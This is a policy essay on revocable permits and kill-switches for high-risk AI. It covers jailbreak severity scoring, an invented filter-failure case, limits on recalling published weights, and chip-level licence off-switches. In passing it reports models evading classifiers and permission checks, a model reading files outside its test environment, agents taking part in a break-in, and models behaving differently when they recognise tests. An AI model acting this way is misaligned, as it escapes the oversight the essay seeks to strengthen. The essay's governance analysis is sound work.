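*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes a revocable certificate for high-risk AI. The regulator could suspend it after a serious incident, or if the company's evidence proved inaccurate or incomplete, the system changed beyond its approved scope, or the regulator updated its thresholds. A company may fail to meet a new threshold without having done anything wrong, so the regulator should normally give notice before suspending a certificate on that ground. The proposal doesn't expressly cover a failed safeguard or a newly found dangerous ability that has not yet caused an incident. These are probably the most important grounds for a general-purpose model, because the first incident could be an attack.

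**Failed safeguards.** A jailbreak alone can't be enough to revoke a permit, since Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Anthropic's draft severity scale is a better starting point. It rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4 based on how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could find them. A regulator might act immediately at levels 3 and 4 and give notice at level 2.

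A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new scores 0 however often it works. Anthropic's example is the software flaw Log4Shell. A jailbreak that made a model find it in December 2021, before other tools could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. This scoring rule is sensible for one model, but it lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. If three companies released equally dangerous models, each could point to the other two and claim that its own added nothing. The regulator should be able to act against all three together.

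**New dangerous abilities.** The ground should apply when a model crosses a stated threshold that its safeguards were not designed for. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. The company judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could not do this. If outside testers concluded that it could, that would justify a restriction even if Anthropic had followed every rule.

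If someone steals a model's parameters, suspending the developer's service doesn't affect the stolen copy and takes the model away from honest users. The regulator needs the power to order better security and to bar the company from putting more capable models on the same systems until their security improves.

A permit that lists **misleading the regulator** as a ground for revocation should distinguish hiding a failure from disclosing one late. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had been off for eleven months on 133 million contractor chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the company had not noticed the gap earlier. A regulator should treat this as a failed safeguard and ask why nobody had checked. Treating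 the disclosure as an admission of deceit might discourage other companies from reporting their own failures.

The permit should define a serious incident by the model's contribution as well as the damage. A burglary should not count if the chatbot only translated a street sign for the burglar. Companies' own safety policies are little help in drafting this definition. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one company promised to pause development "when necessary" and to withdraw a model as a last resort, but did not specify what would trigger either step.

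### Why incident rates are hard to calculate

A regulator can divide a robotaxi fleet's crashes by the miles it drives, but nobody has agreed on an equivalent of the mile for a general-purpose model. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 evading classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. Even at that rate, a billion monitored outputs could include up to 100,000 such cases.

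The choice of unit can also change the conclusion. In the hijacking test described above, the attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. About 9% of the attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 31 of the scenarios (78%). The share of attempts is more relevant if the company cuts off attackers after a few tries, while the share of scenarios is more relevant if they can keep trying. A permit that required only a failure rate below 10% would let the company choose which of the two to report.

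Most of the records are private. A developer sees the requests it receives, but a customer may hold the only record of what its product did next. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists access to these logs and measuring the effects of models after release as unsolved problems. Customers' logs may contain medical or business secrets, so a regulator can't simply demand them all.

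The harm also tends to appear outside the developer's own systems. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July break-in without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents. An ordinary victim of a cyberattack may never learn that a model helped the attacker.

Even a confirmed link doesn't show how much difference the model made. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) tries to estimate how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of each misuse case, but nobody can observe what the same criminals would have done without AI.

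### What the available evidence can supply

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, describe tests of abilities and safeguards in much more detail than a crash report describes a car. They still depend largely on which tests the developer chooses, and they can contain mistakes. For example, Gray Swan, which supplied the hijacking tests, found that it had mislabelled some settings in earlier cards.

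Outside testing finds problems that the developer misses. One of Anthropic's partners caught Fable 5.1 reading files outside its test environment, then discovered that the older Fable 5 had used the same exploit. Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its own tests, caught this and other recent incidents. According to Perez, the initial account of OpenAI's agents described a single system that strayed, but later reports by OpenAI and by independent researchers at METR and Redwood Research showed that hundreds of agents had taken part.

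Incident reports can show how a failure happened, but only if the company shares enough detail. In the letter described above, members of Congress complained that Anthropic had not given them information they requested about three incidents. A permit would let a regulator demand such information.

The regulator should therefore rely less on incident rates than it would for cars, and more on repeatable tests. It can send a model 10,000 requests overnight without endangering the public. These tests work best for checking safeguards against human misuse. They are less reliable for assessing the model's own conduct, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic found signs that Mythos 5.1 sometimes recognised tests without saying so.

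### From blocking one user to full shutdown

O'Brien and colleagues describe five kinds of deployment correction as tools that a developer could combine. A regulator could also order them roughly by how many lawful users would lose something under each.

| Step | Example | A problem it suits | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block an account or group | A few known abusers | They may open new accounts |
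| Limits on frequency | Cap requests per hour | Harm that depends on volume, such as mass fraud | One dangerous answer may be enough |
| Limits on capabilities | Filter certain answers or reduce an agent's autonomy | A dangerous ability that the company can isolate | Someone may find a new jailbreak |
| Limits on uses | Ban high-stakes applications or cut off web browsing | A fault that is dangerous only in some settings | The developer may not know how customers use the model |
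| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, power it off or delete it | A danger that nobody can isolate | Copies may exist outside the company's control |

The order is approximate, because a limit of one request a day would be close to a shutdown. The regulator should be able to start at any step, just as California's DMV can suspend a fleet without first restricting it.

Companies should normally handle the lowest step themselves. The National (2026) reported that Anthropic banned a group of accounts over biology research it considered suspicious, partly because of an institution linked to a grant. A company can reasonably refuse a customer on such evidence. If the government ordered the ban, it would be restricting a named person on suspicion, and that person should have a chance to reply.

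An allowlist, which names users who keep access when everyone else loses it, can make the higher steps much less harmful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest exempting customers such as emergency services. But in their own example of a full shutdown, the company considers keeping access for approved customers and decides that attackers could break into those accounts.

Each step also has to work in practice. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and found that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 cases he kept. Where a stop had been possible, what was missing was mostly someone with the authority to order it in cases of informational and economic harm, and mostly the technical means in cases involving agents. A permit supplies the authority, but the company has to supply the technical means, so the regulator should require a drill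 of every step before release. Such a drill would have shown that Anthropic could not apply the June 2026 order to foreigners alone.

### An invented case

Suppose that in 2028 a fictional company called Larkfield holds a permit for a chatbot. One condition is that the chatbot's filter must block at least 99% of the dangerous biology requests in the regulator's secret test. All the figures below are also invented.

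| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 March | An outside tester reports a new way of wording requests that gets past the filter |
| 8 March | The regulator tries it on 400 requests, and 48 get through |
| 10 March | The regulator restricts biology for general users with immediate effect |
| 13 March | Larkfield requests a hearing |
| 20 March | A judge from outside the regulator, with security clearance, hears the case |
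| 24 March | The judge upholds the order |
| 2 April | Larkfield fails a retest, with 11 failures in 1,000 requests |
| 20 April | Larkfield passes a second retest, with 2 failures in 1,000 new requests |
| 22 April | The regulator lifts the restriction and begins 60 days' probation |

The filter failed in 12% of the tests on 8 March. Allowing for chance, the true failure rate is probably between 9% and 16%, so Larkfield has clearly broken the condition. The breach alone doesn't show an urgent danger, so the regulator asks three biologists to compare the 48 answers from the failed tests with what two widely available models provide. They find that nine of the answers would give an attacker serious new help.

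The order requires Larkfield to send almost all biology questions from general users to an older model, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5. Before relying on this, the regulator repeats the 400 requests with the broader filter in place. None gets past the filter, and the older model gives no dangerous answers. The 1,200 laboratories Larkfield has vetted keep full access, and everyone can still use the chatbot for other subjects. That day, the regulator publishes its reasons and the terms of the retest, but not the wording of the jailbreak.

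At the hearing, Larkfield argues that only nine of the 400 requests produced anything dangerous and that its logs show no sign of a real attack. The judge accepts both points but upholds the order. The permit limits failures so that the regulator doesn't have to wait for an attack, and the biologists' findings justify acting before a hearing.

To pass the retest, Larkfield may have at most four failures in 1,000 new requests. A filter that fails 1% of the time has about a 3% chance of passing, and one that fails 0.2% of the time has about a 95% chance. A test of 300 requests with no failures allowed would be nearly as strict on the worse filter, but it would reject the better one 45% of the time. The requests must cover many different tasks, since 1,000 versions of one question would reveal little about how the filter handles other tasks. Larkfield must also answer at least 950 of 1,000 harmless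 biology questions, or it could pass by blocking everything.

After the first failure, Larkfield has to explain what it has changed before it can try again. Otherwise it could keep taking the test until it passed by chance. With five attempts, the filter that fails 1% of the time would have about a 14% chance of passing at least once.

During probation, the regulator sends the model 250 new requests a week and will restore the restriction if five or more get through in any week. It lets all users return at once because readmitting a random tenth of them would also readmit about a tenth of any attackers, and one attacker might be enough to cause harm.

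A reasonable regulator could have decided several of these points differently. If nobody but the tester knew the jailbreak and Larkfield could watch its logs for attempts to use it, giving Larkfield 72 hours to repair the filter might have been fairer than an immediate order. If the jailbreak's wording was already spreading online, or the broader filter had also failed, the regulator should have shut off the chatbot entirely for general users. It could also have suspended the laboratories' access until Larkfield had checked the security of their accounts.

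The pass mark is the most debatable choice. If Larkfield closes an account after three suspicious requests, someone with 100 accounts still gets 300 attempts. If the filter fails 0.2% of the time, that person has about a 45% chance of getting at least one answer. The main argument for accepting this risk is that one answer will seldom be enough to build a weapon. A regulator that disagreed could demand 3,000 requests without a failure, which would indicate a failure rate below about 0.1%. The extra tests would cost little, but Larkfield would need a much better filter, and its general users might wait months for it.

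## Whether a suspended model can be stopped, and who bears the cost

Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, could carry out the regulator's order in a day because every question to its chatbot went through servers it controlled. Many developers have less control because they let cloud companies host their models, install copies on customers' machines, or publish the weights (the trained parameters) for anyone to download. The times below are rough estimates, since there have been few orders to test them against.

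| How people get the model | Who can switch it off | How fast | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the developer's servers only | The developer | Minutes to hours | The developer's own internal use |
| Through several cloud companies | The developer and each cloud company | Hours to days | Any host that is slow or outside the regulator's reach |
| On customers' own machines | Each customer | Days to weeks | Forgotten, hidden or offline copies |
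| As published weights | Each person with a copy | Never completely | Downloaded copies and models built from them |

If a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can stop the service by refusing requests, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. The regulator still has to say whether the developer's staff and agents must stop using the model too.

A cloud company that hosts a model may hold a copy of the weights and run the service itself, so the regulator should send its order to the developer and every host at the same time. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to record who has access to each model and where it runs, which would give the regulator a list of hosts to notify. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates cutting off cloud customers as possible now but notes that customers can move to a provider in a less regulated country. This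 matters most for customers who have their own copy of the weights, since those who only rent access have no model to move.

Suppose instead that a bank runs the model in its own data centre. The developer could make the software check every week that it still has permission to run, but the bank's engineers might be able to remove that check, and it wouldn't work at secure sites with no internet connection. Most banks would obey a legal order to stop using the model anyway, because keeping it isn't worth a dispute with a regulator. A forgotten backup copy is the more likely problem. The permit could require the developer to keep a register of these installations, and each customer to confirm in writing that it has shut down its copies.

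### Why nobody can recall published weights

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills a 140-gigabyte file, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in about 19 minutes. The copy works as well as the original and runs without contacting the developer. If 50,000 people download the file before a suspension order and 99.9% of them delete it, 50 copies remain, and any of their owners can publish the model again. Websites can search for exact copies of the file, but they will miss any copy that someone has retrained slightly or saved at lower numerical precision.

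O'Brien and colleagues call their proposed corrections "largely unenforceable" for open models. A regulator can still reach several of the businesses between the file and the public:

- download sites, which can remove the file
- cloud companies, which can stop selling the model as a ready-made service
- app stores, which can remove apps built on it
- companies that use it in their products, which the regulator can fine

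These measures could end most ordinary use of suspended models, especially the largest, which need more computing power than most people own. They would work fairly well against a tutoring app that gives children dangerous advice, but would do little against a skilled attacker, who needs only one copy of the model.

The attacker might also rent servers and run the model under another name. Ansari cites software that detects AI training on cloud servers with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Detecting that a customer is training some model is also much easier than detecting that they are running a forbidden one.

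Permission to publish weights is therefore closer to a one-off approval than to a revocable permit. If the main danger is that a few people will misuse a model, the regulator has to check for that risk before publication.

### Stolen weights and foreign services

A stolen copy is as hard to recall as a published one, and the regulator doesn't know who has it. Theft can also make other companies' models less safe. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, the weights of one company's model leak, and people use them to find ways around the filters on a second company's model. The second company then has to withdraw its model.

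If a foreign company runs the service, a regulator can order local internet providers and app stores to block it, as Indonesia and Malaysia did with Grok. Determined users can often get around such blocks by routing their traffic through another country. Domestic businesses are easier to control because they have offices and bank accounts that the regulator can reach. But a block protects people mainly from their own use of the model. It doesn't stop a criminal abroad from using the same model to attack the country's hospitals. To prevent that, the regulator needs help from the government where the service runs.

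### Chips that need a renewable licence

Every copy of a model has to run on a chip, so some researchers propose building the control into the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes offline licensing. A licence permits a certain amount of computing, a meter tracks how much the chip has done, and the chip slows down or stops when the licence runs out.

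Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design. It puts thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, on each chip. Each block goes through these steps:

1. The block generates a random number that it will use only once.
2. The chip's owner sends the number to the authority that issues licences.
3. The authority signs the number with a secret key, which produces a licence for that block alone.
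4. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up part of the allowance. When none is left, the block stops the part of the chip it controls.

Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use about 0.5% of the transistors on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

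The authority stops a chip by refusing to renew its licence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) explains that the authority can't rely on sending a stop signal, because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block the signal.

Petrie suggests that licences last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't stop the chips, but this makes suspension slower. If licences last a week and expire on different days, a chip will run for three and a half days on average after the authority stops renewing them. Petrie's licences also allow a set number of operations rather than days, so an owner who ran a chip at a tenth of its usual speed could make a week's allowance last ten weeks. O'Gara and colleagues list elapsed time as another thing a meter could count. Counting time would suit suspension better, but it would need a clock that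 the owner couldn't alter.

Offline sites are a smaller problem than they seem because they could receive licences on physical media, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests. The paper describes offline licensing as a "pause button".

A basic licence controls the chip rather than the model, which is its main weakness for a regulator. If one server runs 20 companies' models, refusing its licences stops all 20. Refusing licences makes sense when a shipment of chips has been stolen, but it is a poor way to suspend a single product.

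Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees could be more selective. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks everything entering or leaving the chip. A developer could encrypt a model so that it runs only on approved chips and only with its safeguards on. If approval to run the model also had to be renewed, the regulator could stop the model by letting the approval lapse, and the chip could still do other work. It would then be about as hard for the bank with its own data centre to ignore a suspension as for a customer who rents access.

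### How mature the designs are

Ansari's April 2026 review classes off-switches built into chips as technically plausible but without a working prototype. It cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If work had started that month, the controls would become common between late 2031 and 2034. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that chips already in use would keep running for a long time without these controls, so anyone with published or stolen weights could run them on those chips.

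Congress is considering a more modest requirement in the Chip Security Act, which would make exporters provide a way to check whether advanced chips have been illegally diverted. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a version that gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose this requirement and accepts periodic inspections as one method. Another method is to time a chip's reply to a signal. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away.

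The chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but a sponsor of the bill says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Congress may include the measure in its annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported on 3 December that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had backed adding a group of chip bills to it. Tracking would help a regulator find a smuggled chip, but the regulator would still need another way to switch it off.

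### Who would hold the off-switch

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that an off-switch built into a chip would create a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. It cites the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip introduced in 1993 with built-in government access. Researchers found fundamental flaws in that chip. The company also compares an off-switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake.

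The warning about hackers applies only partly to Petrie's design, because somebody who stole the signing key could unlock chips but couldn't directly switch them off. An attacker could still disable every chip permanently by destroying all copies of the key, or cut communications for long enough to stop the chips until somebody restored contact. Petrie recommends keeping backups of the key in several places and requiring several parties to approve each use. NVIDIA also mentions hospital scanners and air-traffic systems, which a rule limited to large AI data centres could mostly exempt.

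A more serious worry is that the legitimate keyholder could misuse its control over licences. During a trade dispute, for example, one government could withhold them to shut down another country's data centres. China's internet regulator had already accused Nvidia of hiding kill switches in its chips, which the company denies, according to heise online's *Nvidia's response to China*. Ansari considers sovereignty the main objection to remote disabling, ahead of any technical problem. This objection is harder to dismiss because the American government did not publish its reasons for the June 2026 withdrawal.

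Petrie, Aarne and colleagues suggest sharing the power among governments, but how easily the chips can be stopped would depend heavily on the voting rule. If nine governments take part and every one must sign a licence, any one of them can stop the chips by refusing. If one signature is enough, the chips stop only when all nine refuse. A majority rule avoids both extremes, though rival governments would still have to trust it.

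They also propose a "bill of rights" for chip owners, under which small clusters and certain approved models could always run. This would limit abuse, but if an approved model later proved dangerous, the regulator couldn't reliably withdraw the approval. Exempting small clusters is safer because attackers could usually find that much computing power elsewhere.

### What people lost with GPT-4o

The best evidence of how losing a model affects its users comes from OpenAI's own decision to retire GPT-4o. On 7 August 2025 the company launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) explained that some paying users had needed more time to move their work and preferred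 the old model's warmth. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o again, and it did so on 13 February.

Some of the losses were professional. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from August 2025. About 13% described relying on the model for work or other practical tasks. One person who used it in a creative business called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business". A company that has spent months adjusting its instructions to one model may have to repeat much of that work with another.

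About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or friend. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) found such feelings in 78% of 74 Japanese posts and 38% of 76 English ones. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) studied 61,846 posts up to March 2026. Among those that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, and 28% said nothing else was an adequate replacement.

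These studies show what the protesters cared about, but not how many users felt the same way. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who were content with GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag. OpenAI said that by January 2026 only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but in a service with hundreds of millions of users, that could be several hundred thousand people.

The GPT-4o case doesn't show what happens when essential services depend on a model, which is the most dangerous kind of dependence. Nobody has reported that an ambulance service or power station stopped working when GPT-4o was withdrawn. But if a hospital relied on a model to catch dangerous drug combinations and had cut the number of pharmacists who used to check for them, an overnight suspension could harm patients before the hospital could bring the pharmacists back.

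### When users turn to something worse

When a model is withdrawn, some people find a substitute. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to recreate GPT-4o themselves. A substitute may have weaker safeguards, and the regulator may know less about it.

Suppose users of a suspended model can switch to a substitute that causes ten times as much harm per user. If more than a tenth of them switch and the rest stop using AI for that purpose, the suspension increases total harm. If the substitute is only twice as harmful, more than half would have to switch. The regulator should therefore find out where users are likely to go before it suspends a model, especially if many of them are lonely or unwell. Average harm per user is less useful for judging a rare, catastrophic danger. For that, the regulator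 should ask whether the few people who want to do serious harm could do it with the substitute.

### How dependence discourages action

If stopping a model would cost its users $10 million a day for two weeks, the total would be $140 million. An order that would prevent $1 billion of damage would be worth that cost only if the chance of the damage were above 14%. Fallbacks that cut the cost by 80% would lower the threshold to 2.8%. The regulator could then act on much weaker evidence, which is often all that regulators have in the first days of an emergency.

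A popular model can also do more damage, so greater use doesn't always strengthen the case for leaving it on. But officials hear from angry customers within hours of a suspension, and nobody can identify the attack it prevented. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses depended on either. They worry that companies will be slower to withdraw models that customers have built into their products.

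The GPT-4o case gives this concern some support. Wu reports that OpenAI said GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o, yet brought GPT-4o back. OpenAI had not called GPT-4o too dangerous to offer, so the case doesn't show that it would have restored the model in an emergency. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. Naito argues that strong attachment shortens the time in which a regulator can intervene. That is plausible, but Naito's 150 posts from two days of protest can't show how regulators would behave.

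### Notice, fallbacks and continuity plans

Notice periods work best for planned withdrawals. After the first protest, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any later retirement, according to ITPro's *OpenAI admits losing access to GPT-4o will feel frustrating for users*. Users got 15 days' notice of the February retirement. Wu found that posting still peaked around that date, although the campaign had by then had six months to organise. Notice probably helped businesses test a replacement more than it comforted people attached to the model. In an emergency, notice can be harmful because it also warns attackers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest contacting safety-critical customers first, so that a hospital, for example, can prepare even if everyone else learns of the order only when it takes effect.

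Fallback models help only if customers have already tested them. An older version may behave differently from the suspended one or have the same fault. After the retirement, OpenAI kept a version of GPT-4o available to software developers, but Wu notes that four days later it removed the version closest to the one in ChatGPT. A rival company's model is less likely to have the same fault, but it may not have enough capacity if every customer switches at once. For the hospital, the final fallback should be pharmacists who still know how to do the checks.

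Partial restrictions reduce disruption most when the danger lies in one capability. Under an order like Larkfield's, people attached to the chatbot could keep talking to it. The developer can add the filter for such a restriction to its own servers in hours, but it can't add one to a copy on somebody else's computer. A company that wants to install a powerful model on customers' machines should therefore have to show in advance how it would restrict those copies.

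**Continuity plans** make the other measures more reliable. The permit could require the developer to maintain a fallback and an up-to-date list of customers whose failure could endanger lives. The developer's contracts should also allow safety suspensions without penalties for lost service. O'Brien and colleagues warn that ordinary uptime guarantees could otherwise push a company to bring back a dangerous model too soon.

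Customers should have duties too, in proportion to what could go wrong. A hospital or power company could be required to run for a day each year without the model, while a florist that uses it to write advertisements needs no formal plan. The developer should pay for refunds, because it earned money from the model and is best placed to prevent the fault. It should not have to cover every customer's lost profits, because one suspension could then bankrupt it, and that risk would give it a strong reason to hide faults. Most customers will therefore bear some of the cost, so before they build a business on the model, they have good reason to ask what happens if it stops.
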